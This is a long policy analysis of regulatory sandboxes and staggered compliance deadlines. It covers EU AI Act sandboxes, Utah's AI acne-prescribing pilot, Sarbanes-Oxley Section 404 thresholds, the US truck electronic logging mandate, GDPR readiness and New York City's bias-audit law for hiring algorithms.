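The Mercatus Center's *The Sandbox Paradox* takes a middle position. The center, a research group that generally favours free markets, worries that a sandbox gives its members a regulatory privilege, but thinks sandboxes can be useful if regulators admit as many qualified firms as possible, set the terms in advance, limit the duration and publish detailed findings. Open entry would make the official endorsement less valuable, but it would be expensive if every firm needs a case officer. Publishing the findings is cheaper and would answer more of Allen's objections.

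### AI sandboxes in Europe and Britain

The EU AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox in operation, or to share one with other states. In July 2026, the EU postponed the deadline from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The law firm Cooley summarises the change in *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*.

These sandboxes are meant partly to help firms and authorities work out how to comply with the Act, but the timing makes that difficult. Under the new dates, the duties for stand-alone high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, take effect four months after the sandbox deadline. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day and runs six-month tests like the FCA's, the first results will arrive two months after the duties apply. The original timetable was worse, because both deadlines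 fell on the same day. Countries that open their sandboxes early will avoid the problem, and their findings could help firms elsewhere if the authorities publish them.

The sandboxes offer limited relief from the rules. The Act exempts participants from administrative fines if they follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, but they remain liable for damage to others. Its reporting duties are stronger than those of most fintech sandboxes. The authority must write an exit report on each project's results and lessons. It must also report every year on incidents and any changes it recommends to the Act, and publish that report or a summary.

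The same 2026 regulation authorises the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose AI models, to set up an EU-level sandbox with priority for smaller companies, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The law firm CMS, commenting on the plans, said the sandbox would start in 2028.

On 4 December 2026, the member states also agreed on non-binding common principles for sandboxes in every field. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reports that the text calls for clear entry conditions, an exit strategy, and procedures to stop tests that could cause harm. It also includes guidance on collecting and analysing results, and encourages joint guidance on evaluating the sandboxes themselves. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, saw the Commission's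 earlier proposal for the text as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. If so, the evaluation guidance is very important, because without it officials could simplify a rule just because firms in a sandbox found it inconvenient.

The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) describes the AI Act as a space for continual experiments and regulatory learning, which also makes the Act less stable. Firms have less reason to build for a rule early if they expect the next test to change it.

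In Britain, the FCA added two AI schemes in 2025. The Supercharged Sandbox, which it runs with the chipmaker Nvidia, gives firms computing power and data for early experiments. AI Live Testing is for firms ready to use an AI system in the market, and gives them technical and regulatory support as they do. The sandbox can show whether an idea works on prepared data, but only live testing can show how customers react to it. Gans made the same distinction between learning in a laboratory and learning from use.

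Regulators have also run AI sandboxes on privacy law, including in Britain and Norway. Colombia's sandbox on privacy in AI systems is a rare case with a visible result, the country's first official guidelines on AI and personal data, issued in 2024. The authorities might have written guidelines without the sandbox, but outsiders can at least read them and compare them with the tests.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

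A state-approved pilot in Utah, which began on 5 October 2026, allows an AI system from Nolla Health to prescribe acne treatments with gradually less supervision. The system can issue new prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. Physicians then review prescriptions after they are issued until the 500th patient, and check a weekly sample from then on. Utah had already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications.

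The first stage of Utah's pilot works like the FCA's tests of automated advice, in which an adviser checked the software's advice before customers acted on it. Utah has added a schedule for removing the check, so the pilot produces evidence about supervision as well as the product.

The number of patients limits what that evidence can show. If physicians find no serious errors in the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. After 500 patients without a serious error, it could still be as high as about 6 in 1,000. That may be acceptable for an acne cream, but the same schedule would be much too short for a drug with potentially fatal interactions.

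Weekly sampling is slower still. If physicians check 20 decisions a week (an invented figure) and the AI makes a serious error in 1 of every 100, they have an 18 percent chance of seeing an error in any given week and would need five to six weeks on average to find the first one. An error that affects only one group of patients could go unnoticed for much longer unless physicians deliberately sample that group.

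The stages are also defined by the number of patients. A state that copied the schedule could return the AI to full approval if its error rate passed a set limit. It could also restart the count whenever the company replaces the underlying model, because the first 100 approvals may otherwise be evidence about a system the company no longer uses.

### What the schemes measure

The table compares the main information each scheme is designed to produce with what else a regulator would need to judge the effect on the public.

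| Scheme | Main information | Still missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FCA fintech sandbox, first year | Completed tests, planned launches, investment, use of safeguards | Customer losses, and what the firms would have done otherwise |
| FCA AI Live Testing | How a firm's AI system performs in live use | Results for similar customers served without it |
| EU national AI sandboxes | Results and lessons from each project, incidents, suggested changes to the Act | Harm after firms leave, compared with systems that never entered |
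| Utah prescribing pilot | Whether physicians agree with the AI's prescriptions | Patients' recovery and side effects, compared with ordinary care |

The gap in the Utah row matters because a physician's approval is only a proxy for the outcome. If the physician sees the same photographs and answers as the AI, both can miss the same problem. A reviewer who has approved 80 sensible prescriptions in a row may also read the next one less carefully. Adding a few deliberately wrong prescriptions to the review queue, and stopping them before they reached patients, would show how often physicians catch errors.

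Measuring the benefit would require following patients after the prescription. Utah could offer the service to a randomly chosen half of the people who apply and refer the rest to a doctor. Three months later, it could compare the two groups' skin, side effects and waiting times for treatment. The comparison should include people in the second group who never saw a doctor. If the AI makes slightly more mistakes than a physician but treats many people who would otherwise go untreated, its rate of agreement with physicians would not measure its main advantage.

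## Natural experiments with staggered deadlines

Firms choose whether to apply for a regulatory sandbox, so researchers struggle to tell whether good results come from the scheme or from the kind of firms that apply. A staggered deadline partly avoids this problem, because the government decides who has to comply first. Researchers have studied two American cases in detail. In one, larger companies had to follow an accounting rule years before smaller ones. In the other, all truck drivers had the same deadline, but inspectors were lenient with violators for the first fifteen weeks.

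### Section 404 and the $75 million threshold

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 covers internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent fraud and mistakes in its accounts. Managers must assess these controls every year and publish their conclusion, and the company's outside auditor must examine them and give an opinion. Public companies had needed adequate controls since 1977. As Coates and Srinivasan explain in *SOX after Ten Years* (2014), a review of more than 120 studies, Section 404 added a duty to disclose weaknesses.

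The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, first proposed to apply Section 404 to every public company from September 2003. After taking comments, it gave all companies more time, and small ones the most. Small companies were those with a public float (the market value of shares held by outsiders) below $75 million. Larger companies had to comply for financial years ending on or after 15 November 2004. The SEC set small companies a date for the auditor's check, then moved it six times. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2008) traces the changes up to 2006, and later SEC releases cover the rest.

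| Decision | Auditor's check applies to small companies' financial years ending on or after |
| --- | --- |
| May 2003 | 15 April 2005 |
| February 2004 | 15 July 2005 |
| March 2005 | 15 July 2006 |
| September 2005 | 15 July 2007 |
| December 2006 | 15 December 2008 |
| June 2008 | 15 December 2009 |
| October 2009 | 15 June 2010 |
| 2010, by Congress | Never |

The managers' own assessment did reach small companies, for years ending on or after 15 December 2007.

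A company with a float of $76 million is much like one with $74 million, but in 2004 only the larger one had to comply. Comparing companies close to the threshold therefore gives a better estimate of the rule's effect than comparing all large companies with all small ones.

### What the first year cost

In a 2010 study, the economist Peter Iliev used the threshold to estimate what Section 404 cost companies in 2004. Some companies might have pushed their float below $75 million to escape the rule, so Iliev collected data on 301 companies and used their float from 2002, before anyone knew where the threshold would be, to predict which side of it they would be on in 2004 (Dharmapala, 2016, *Estimating the Compliance Costs of Securities Regulation*).

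Iliev found that compliance lowered the value of the companies in his sample and raised their audit fees by 86 percent. For the average company, which had a market value of about $135 million, the increase was about $528,000. Coates and Srinivasan consider the study well designed but warn that its fee estimate overstates the long-run cost. Some companies were paying to fix controls that the 1977 law had already required, and much of the work only had to be done once. The estimate also doesn't apply to big companies, which account for most of the money involved.

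Haste probably raised costs too. Congress had created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to supervise auditors. The board's instructions for the new check, Auditing Standard No. 2, received final approval on 17 June 2004, and the first companies had to comply for financial years ending five months later. *Implementing Auditing Standard No. 5*, a 2008 PCAOB speech to the board's inspectors, describes "something approaching a crisis atmosphere". Companies finished their own assessments late, and audit firms were short of staff. The SEC had published no guidance for managers, so many of them tried to follow the auditors' standard. The auditors knew that inspectors would review their work but not what the inspectors would look for, so they were cautious.

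Costs fell after the first year. A survey of Fortune 1000 companies put the average first-year cost at $5.9 million, and similar surveys found a drop of 15 to 40 percent in the second year. By 2012, companies worth less than $10 billion were paying an average of $350,000 for the auditor's check. Iliev's figure is therefore best read as the cost of complying first, at short notice, under a standard that the board later replaced.

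### Companies that stayed small

A size threshold gives companies near it a reason not to grow. This reason was especially strong until December 2005, because a company that crossed $75 million could leave the stricter category only after its revenue and float had both stayed below $25 million for two years.

Gao and colleagues studied companies with a market value of $150 million or less, comparing those below the threshold with larger ones that had to comply. They checked whether the differences between the two groups had grown since 1999–2001, before the Act. After the first postponement, the companies below the threshold became about 8.5 percentage points more likely to still be below it a year later.

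They seem to have managed this partly by investing less. Companies with a float between $45 million and $75 million cut investment by 3.3 percent of their assets compared with companies further below the threshold. They also became more likely to pay cash to shareholders, and the number of shares held by outsiders fell by about 4 percent compared with the smaller companies.

Some companies seem to have gamed the SEC's test, which used their float on one day a year, the last business day of their second financial quarter. Companies below the threshold published more bad news during that quarter and were less likely to report a rise in earnings, and their earnings rebounded in the third quarter. The bad-news result rests on only 175 company-quarters, but the timing is hard to explain without gaming.

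In the published version of the study, Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009) found no evidence that managers also wanted to avoid scrutiny of their own perks.

Dharmapala used far more data, about 161,000 annual reports from 1993 to 2015. Before the Act, the number of companies changed smoothly around $75 million. From 2003 there were 257 more observations between $66 million and $75 million than the 1,334 he expected, an excess of 19 percent. Many were between $69 million and $71 million, as one would expect, since a company can't fully control its share price on the test day and needs a margin.

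He estimated from this that companies near the threshold were acting as if compliance would cost them a net total of $4–6 million. That equals eight to eleven years of the extra audit fees that Iliev found, although Dharmapala expected most companies to plan only a few years ahead. Companies may have been counting staff time and other costs that don't appear in audit fees, or the estimate may be too high. The estimate also depends on assumptions about how many companies would otherwise have been near the threshold, and it leaves out benefits to other investors because it reflects only what companies gained or lost.

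### Whether Section 404 reduced investment

Some early studies found that US companies invested less after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act than British and Canadian ones. Albuquerque and Zhu re-examined one of these studies in *Has Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act Discouraged Corporate Investment?* and found that the decline had begun in 1999, three years before Congress passed the Act.

Their own study, published in *Management Science* in 2018, compared 455 companies just above and just below $75 million from 2002 to 2005. The companies that had to comply increased investment more than the others did. They also got larger bank loans with less collateral, which suggests that lenders trusted their accounts more.

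This is good evidence against a large fall in investment among complying companies. The finding that they invested more is less certain, because Gao and colleagues' results suggest that companies just below $75 million may have held back investment to stay there. If so, complying companies' investment would look higher by comparison even if Section 404 had not raised it. Albuquerque and Zhu also describe the exempt companies as those that stayed below the threshold from 2002 to 2004. If they left out companies that grew past it, their comparison group would contain too many companies that weren't expanding.

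The two studies may well have measured the same gap and explained it differently. I put more weight on avoidance because Gao and colleagues found that companies close to the threshold cut back more than companies far below it, though neither group had to comply. If avoidance explains the gap, the exemption itself may have discouraged investment.

### The lighter audit standard of 2007

The PCAOB used the first two rounds of audits to find out what was wrong with its standard. It inspected audit firms, held two public discussions with the SEC, and met auditors of small companies. Its *Report on the Initial Implementation of Auditing Standard No. 2* (2005) set out the problems it had found in the first year. The board concluded that the audits had improved financial reporting but had cost more than expected, partly because auditors were doing unnecessary work; it had heard of companies with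 20,000 "key controls".

The board proposed a replacement in December 2006. According to PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 5* (2007), it received 175 comment letters, most of them supportive. Commenters had already worked with the old standard, so they could describe how particular requirements had turned out. For example, the proposal required a yearly walkthrough of every significant process, in which an auditor follows a transaction through the company's systems from start to finish. A few commenters thought this was too little, and many wanted no such requirement. The board decided that some auditors had been doing walkthroughs just to satisfy the rule. It dropped the requirement but kept the underlying duty to understand where errors could arise.

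Under the final standard, adopted in May 2007, auditors were to concentrate on the controls where a failure would matter most. They could use what they had learned in earlier years and rely more on other people's testing, and the standard explained how to scale down the work for small companies. The main text shrank from 89 pages to 40.

In a large SEC survey that Coates and Srinivasan cite, most respondents said the 2007 changes had cut costs by a quarter or more a year. Costs had already been falling as everyone gained experience, so the new standard doesn't explain the whole reduction. Another study they cite found that audit fees came to match each client's risk of fraud more closely, which experience alone is less likely to explain.

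The lighter standard doesn't seem to be why the audits looked better. By the third year, before the standard took effect, large companies disclosed about a third as many serious weaknesses as in the first. Restatements, which correct accounts a company has already published, were also falling among companies that had to comply, but still rising among small ones.

This is one of the clearest cases of a regulator learning from a phased rollout. The new standard still came two and a half years after the first application date, and larger companies bore the consequences of the mistakes in the meantime.

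### How the postponement became an exemption

The 2007 changes were supposed to benefit small companies. In June 2008 the SEC postponed the auditor's check for these companies, partly so that its staff could study whether the changes had made the check affordable. By October 2009 the staff had finished the study, managers had their own guidance, and auditors had instructions for auditing small companies.

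But the study came out only ten weeks before the duty was to take effect. In *Internal Control Over Financial Reporting in Exchange Act Periodic Reports* (2009), the SEC said it was concerned that many small companies had not prepared while they waited for the results. It postponed the date by another six months, without taking comments first, and said it did not expect to postpone it again. Congress then permanently exempted small companies in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010.

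The sequence fits the earlier model, in which firms that expect a delay don't prepare, which makes the delay more likely. Gao and colleagues reported that the first extension had raised expectations of more extensions and perhaps an exemption, and other researchers found that small companies' share prices rose when the SEC announced more extensions. However, the SEC didn't say how many companies were unprepared, and small businesses had opposed the rule from the start, so Congress might have exempted them even if they had all been ready.

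Small companies were exempted just as the cheaper standard was ready to be tried on them, so nobody found out what it would have cost them. The only costs measured near the threshold are those of the old standard.

There is some evidence that the exemption did harm. *Was Dodd-Frank Justified in Exempting Small Firms from Section 404b Compliance?* finds that the quality of financial reporting got significantly worse among exempt companies but not among those on the other side of the threshold. The study doesn't weigh this decline against the cost of compliance, but it suggests that the permanent exemption may have been premature.

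In May 2026 the SEC proposed to go much further, by requiring the auditor's check only from companies whose float has reached $2 billion for two years in a row. Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework* reports the SEC's estimate that this would exempt about 81 percent of public companies. Those companies account for only 6.5 percent of total float, so the check would still cover most of the market by value.

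### The electronic logging mandate

US truck drivers may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour working day. For decades they recorded their hours in paper logbooks, which were so easy to falsify that people in the industry called them "joke books". In 2012 Congress ordered the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking, to require electronic logging devices. These connect to the engine and record when the truck is moving. The limits on hours stayed the same.

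The agency issued its rule in December 2015 and applied it from 18 December 2017, which gave carriers two years to prepare. Some carriers could keep older recording devices until 2019. For the first fifteen weeks after the rule applied, enforcement was light and focused on education. From 1 April 2018, inspectors took trucks without a device off the road, and violations counted against a carrier's safety score.

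*Electronic Logging Device Compliance of Small and Medium Size Motor Carriers* (Miller, Bolumole and Schwieterman, 2020) uses weekly survey data on 3,910 small and medium carriers from September to December 2017 to examine how they used the last months before the deadline. Larger carriers in this group were more likely to have installed the devices or started to, but this difference shrank as the deadline approached. Carriers that worked across wider areas were also ahead, and their lead grew.

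The shrinking gap suggests that many small carriers put off the work and then caught up, which is reasonable if a device costs money every year (the agency estimated $495 per truck) and brings the owner little benefit. This pattern also suggests that a longer lead time would mostly have delayed the rush. But carriers reported their own progress, and the survey counted those that had only started installing, so it may overstate how many were ready.

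### Hours violations, crashes and speeding

Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2019) studied the mandate's effects in *Did the Electronic Logging Device Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, using roadside inspections and crash records from January 2017 to September 2018. Supply Chain Dive, a trade publication, reports that inspectors found hours violations in 6 percent of inspections before the mandate, 3.8 percent during light enforcement and 2.5 percent during strict enforcement. Among owner-operators, who drive their own trucks, the rate of intentional violations fell from 10.6 to 8.0 and then 6.0 percent. The true improvement may have been larger, since inspectors must have missed some violations that drivers hid in paper logbooks.

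Crashes did not fall in the same way. Land Line, a truckers' magazine, gives the study's weekly averages as 1,717 before the mandate, 1,912 during light enforcement and 1,703 afterwards. The light phase was mostly in winter, so these averages partly reflect the weather. The researchers also compared the same months of 2017 and 2018. *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, their article in MHL News, reports that weekly crashes rose by 11.6 percent among owner-operators and by about as much among carriers with two to six trucks. Large carriers saw a slight drop that could have been chance. After adjusting for freight volume and the number of carriers, the researchers still found no improvement among small carriers compared with large ones.

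The researchers attribute this to drivers hurrying. Most drivers are paid by the mile, so those who can no longer hide an extra hour of work lose income unless they cover more miles in the legal hours. Violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely, rose by about 43 percent among owner-operators, from 248 to 356 a week, compared with 18.6 percent among carriers with two to six trucks and 6.5 percent among large carriers.

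The published version, *Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021), compared small carriers with large ones that had used the devices for years. According to a summary by the Walton College of Business, carriers with a single truck had 43 percent fewer hours violations and 26 percent more unsafe-driving violations. Small carriers' crashes did not fall relative to those of large carriers, and may have risen.

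The crash data are weaker evidence against the mandate than they look. The government had predicted that the mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes a year, which is about 35 a week, or 2 percent of the total. The count rose by 195 a week during the light phase alone, so a real reduction of 35 could easily have gone undetected. Crashes should have fallen by a larger percentage among small carriers, which had the most to change, but that is the group in which they seem to have risen. A count of crashes caused by tired drivers would be a better test, although investigators often can't establish that a driver was tired.

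The speeding result is in dispute. Steve Bryan, chief executive of the data firm Vigillo, told the trade magazine CCJ that speeding violations had fallen dramatically across the industry. He compared the eight months before 1 April 2018 with the eight months after. The mandate already applied for more than three months of the first period, and the two periods covered different seasons. He also combined all carriers, so a fall at large companies could have hidden a rise among owner-operators.

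Bryan's explanation fits this reading. He thought drivers slowed down because companies often install the logging devices as part of a wider system that reports each truck's speed to the office. Owner-operators have no such supervision. Part of the conflict remains, because the 2019 study found more speeding in fleets of every size once strict enforcement began. Running both analyses on the same months, separately for each size of carrier, would probably resolve it.

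### Separating lead time, enforcement and firm size

In trucking, almost two thirds of the fall in hours violations came before strict enforcement began. The devices and the legal duty to use them seem to have reduced violations more than the tougher penalties did. But all carriers went through both phases on the same dates, so no group stayed under light enforcement for comparison. Some carriers may have installed devices in February because they knew that penalties would rise in April, in which case the penalties caused part of the earlier fall. Even under strict enforcement, owner-operators' violations levelled off at 5 to 6 percent, probably because inspections are rare.

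A trucking firm's size mattered mainly because it determined what the firm had to change. Large carriers barely reacted because most already had the devices. Size mattered more directly with Section 404, since part of the cost is the same for every company and so is a heavier burden on small ones. Size also determined a company's deadline, so comparing all large companies with all small ones can't separate the effect of size from the effect of the deadline. The studies of companies close to the $75 million cutoff can, but their results may not hold for a company worth $10 million or $10 billion.

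Neither case measures the effect of lead time. All truckers had the same two-year lead time. Small companies got more than five extra years before the auditor's check and were then exempted from it, so nobody could compare their first-year costs with those of the companies that went early. The five months between the final audit standard and the first deadline were clearly too short, but it's uncertain whether a year would have been enough. To find out, a regulator would have to give similar firms different deadlines, keep to them, and compare each group's first-year costs and errors.

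### What the trucking regulator learned

The FMCSA made much less use of its early phase than the PCAOB did. It told drivers how to comply, but there is little sign that it used those weeks to decide whether the rule needed changing, and strict enforcement began on schedule. Fifteen weeks was too short to learn much about crashes, but inspectors were already recording hours violations and unsafe driving every week. Before raising the penalties, the agency could have checked whether unsafe driving was rising as hours violations fell. Instead, outside researchers reported this pattern in January 2019, nine months after strict enforcement began.

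Consultation had given the agency some warning. In FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues*, a former FMCSA spokesperson said officials had reviewed thousands of comments on problems such as long waits at warehouses and the shortage of parking. These delays make drivers rush. Still, Balthrop said in the University of Arkansas' *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds* that drivers had reacted in ways the agency had not fully anticipated.

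The mandate only enforced limits that already existed, so the obvious correction was to make those limits more flexible, for instance by letting a driver continue another half hour to reach a safe place to stop. The agency was already reconsidering its rules on hours when the 2019 study appeared. Five years after the mandate began, the agency declined to say on the record whether the devices had made the roads safer.

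## Compliance surveys and audits after a single deadline

Section 404 applied to larger companies years before it was due to apply to smaller ones, which gave researchers a comparison group. Most digital rules take effect for everyone on the same date, so researchers often just count how many firms comply after the deadline. These counts are useful only if researchers can see what firms are doing.

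### Two years to prepare for the GDPR

The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main law on personal data, in April 2016. The regulation applied from 25 May 2018, so organisations had two years to prepare.

Estimates of how many organisations were ready vary widely. In 2017 the data-management company Veritas reported that 31 percent of the organisations it surveyed believed they already complied. After asking the same people about specific duties, it concluded that only about 2 percent did. TrustArc, which sells privacy software, put the share at 20 percent soon after the deadline. In a later survey by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, and the consultancy EY, 44 percent called themselves compliant.

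The first and third figures probably differ because the surveys reached different people and asked different questions, not because compliance fell by a third as the deadline passed. "Are you compliant?" is also a poor question for a law with dozens of duties. A privacy officer who knows the law well may answer no, while a manager who has read a summary answers yes, so reported compliance can fall as people learn more. The IAPP's respondents were also judging their own work, and organisations that employ privacy professionals are probably better prepared than most.

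Vendors have a different bias, because a company that sells compliance software benefits from headlines about unprepared firms, and it chooses the questions and decides whether to publish the answers. Its figures may still be accurate. Veritas's questions about specific duties were a better test than asking firms to judge their overall compliance, but the 2 percent figure still depends on how Veritas judged the answers.

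Direct measurements avoid some of these problems. Martin Degeling and colleagues, in *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (2019), repeatedly checked 6,579 popular websites across the EU from December 2017 to October 2018. Of the sites that already had a privacy policy, 73 percent updated it close to the deadline. The share with a cookie notice rose from about 46 percent in January to 62 percent after the deadline, and then progress slowed.

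In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg followed more than 27,000 websites and found that, in the week after the deadline, the sites used 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, for visitors from the EU. By the end of 2018, the number had returned to its earlier level. Websites may have cut back because they feared fines, then added suppliers again when regulators issued few, although some may just have needed time to sort out their contracts.

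Surveys that only count consent notices can overstate compliance, because a visible notice may not be lawful. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Midas Nouwens and colleagues examined consent pop-ups on 680 popular British websites and found that only 12 percent met the minimum conditions they had drawn from European law.

The rush of updates in May 2018 suggests that the deadline mattered more than the lead time, at least for the parts of GDPR compliance that outsiders can see. Organisations may have needed much longer for internal work, such as finding out what data they held. As in trucking, everyone had the same lead time, so nobody can isolate its effect.

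### New York's law on hiring algorithms

New York City passed Local Law 144 in late 2021. It covers employers that use an automated employment decision tool, meaning software that scores, ranks or classifies people for a job or promotion. These employers must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, post a summary of the results on their website, and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can seek up to $1,500 per violation per day.

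The audit compares how often the tool favours people of different sexes and races. If it selects 50 percent of men and 40 percent of women, the impact ratio for women is 40/50, or 0.8. Federal regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply.

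The law gave employers more than a year's notice before it was due to take effect on 1 January 2023, but the department didn't publish its first draft of the detailed rules until 23 September 2022, 100 days before that date. Seyfarth, a law firm that advises employers, wrote in *Comments Regarding Proposed Rules to the Use of Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022) that employers still didn't know what a valid audit had to contain, that few organisations could carry one out, and that employers that had never recorded candidates' race or sex had no time to collect the data.

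In December 2022 the department postponed enforcement until 15 April 2023 because of the number of comments, according to Epstein Becker Green's *New Proposed Rules for NYC’s Automated Employment Decision Tools Law* (2022). The department published a second draft of the rules two weeks later. The legal blog Byte Back (2023) reports that it then delayed enforcement again while it read another large batch of comments. The department adopted the final rules in April, and its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023) gives 5 July 2023 as the date they took effect.

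Employers had about a year and a half after the law passed but only three months with the final text, because the regulator needed most of the lead time to decide what the law meant. Seyfarth had asked for at least 90 days, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022) had asked for at least twelve months.

### How the definition of a covered tool changed

The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The department had to say how much influence counts as substantial.

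| Version | A tool is covered if the employer |
| --- | --- |
| First draft, September 2022 | relies only on its output, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to "overrule or modify" other conclusions |
| Second draft, December 2022 | does the same, but "or modify" is gone |
| Final rule, April 2023 | does the same as in the second draft, with a broader definition of machine learning |

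Two industry groups had asked for the deletion. BSA, an association of software companies, argued in *Comments on the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection’s* (2022) that a tool that merely modified a conclusion did not meet the law's high threshold. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted the whole third test removed, or at least the words "or modify". In its *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022), the department said only that it had changed the definition "to ensure it is focused". It didn't say whose comments had persuaded it, but the change matches the groups' requests unusually closely.

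The department's collection of second-round letters, *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2023), shows that others saw the danger clearly. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, warned of "a loophole that could swallow the law". BABL AI, which audits algorithms, wrote that employers very rarely use tools in any of the three listed ways. Recruiters usually see a score next to other information, so an employer can say that the score was one factor among many.

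Read literally, the second test covers a score weighted at 20 percent if eight other criteria count for 10 percent each, but exempts a score weighted at 49 percent if an interview counts for 51 percent. The research institute Data & Society questioned how anyone would measure these weights, and Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, said that very few organisations do.

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) broadened the definition of machine learning but did not restore "or modify". The second draft had covered only systems refined with training and testing data or a similar technique. Credo AI had objected that this would exempt a program that scores applicants by matching keywords in their résumés. The final rule no longer requires such refinement, but a computer must still help choose the inputs and their importance,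 so a simple keyword matcher probably remains exempt.

Industry lost some arguments. The first draft would have let a company's own staff audit a tool if they had not helped to develop or use it. The second required auditors who neither worked for the employer or vendor nor had a financial interest in them, and the department kept this requirement despite objections from the Chamber and the payroll company ADP. It also refused to let employers replace the detailed results with a general statement. But the definition mattered more than these disputes, because an employer outside the law's scope needs no auditor and publishes no results. Counting each change equally could therefore make the outcome look more balanced than it was.

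It's also unclear who shaped the first draft, which had already narrowed the law before the public could comment on it.

The consultation did correct one technical fault. The first draft compared groups' average scores, and Seyfarth pointed out that averages ignore how widely scores vary. The second draft instead compared the share of each group scoring above the median. Credo AI then pointed out that a tool can treat groups equally at the median but not near the top, where employers usually look for candidates. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but the ten best scores belong to eight men and two women. The official ratio is 1.0, but the ratio of women to men in the top ten is 0.25. Credo AI suggested reporting several cut-offs, which would require no new data, but the department kept only the median.

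### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents as a job applicant would. The search took place in autumn 2023, a few months after enforcement began. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. Across 391 employers, the researchers confirmed 18 posted audits and 13 notices to candidates, and 11 employers had posted both. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, they found 14 audits and 12 notices.

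The true share with an audit could be higher or lower than this 5 percent. The students may have overlooked some documents, and two of the 18 audits turned up only after the researchers wrote to employers. The students also couldn't see notices that employers email to people after they apply. But the researchers deliberately included employers whose audits they had already found, which probably raised the share.

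The bigger problem is that nobody knows how many of the 391 employers should have posted an audit. An employer that didn't post one might not use such a tool, might use it in a way that the definition exempts, might never have heard of the law, or might have commissioned an audit and hidden a bad result. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases like these, where the public can't tell a breach from a lawful exemption. They could therefore count the employers that complied but not those that broke the law.

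Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs. Stopping is lawful and may protect applicants, but it would not appear in a count of posted audits.

Many large employers probably use software to sort applicants. In the comments on the first draft, which the city published as *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022), the hospital group NYU Langone Health said it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in a year and needed data analytics to process them. This doesn't show that its software fell under the final definition, and an outsider can't determine whether it did.

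Employers also have a reason to avoid an audit. A year of daily fines at the top rate comes to $547,500, but a lawsuit under federal discrimination law could cost far more, and a published audit with poor ratios could help the plaintiffs.

### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 44 audit reports, which contained 116 separate audits because some reports covered several tools or jobs. Only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies had posted a report.

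Many of the reports were of little use. Sixteen percent relied on test data instead of records of real applicants, which the rules allow if there are too few real records. In at least one case the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the audit didn't measure how the tool treats people. For 86 percent of the audits, the researchers couldn't find the date when the employer first used the tool, although the rules require it. They found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The other employers may have skipped the yearly audit or stopped using the tool.

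Missing information about applicants was a more general problem. In 83 percent of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants and left those applicants out of the ratios. In a hypothetical example, a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, which gives a ratio of 0.9. The sex of another 20 applicants is unknown. If all 20 were women, the ratio would be 0.75 if the tool rejected them all (45 of 120 selected) and 1.08 if it selected them all (65 of 120).

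Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits that gave enough detail and found that 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.8. That is an extreme case, because it assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to whichever group is being checked. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure fell to 28 percent. Even so, readers of these audits often can't tell whether a tool is above or below the threshold.

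The published ratios also look better when counted individually than when counted by audit. Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 percent of audits. The samples differ, but the figures are compatible because each audit report contains many ratios (about 30 on average in the earlier study), and a single low ratio places an audit in the 53 percent. With so many small groups, some low ratios will occur by chance.

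### What the State Comptroller found

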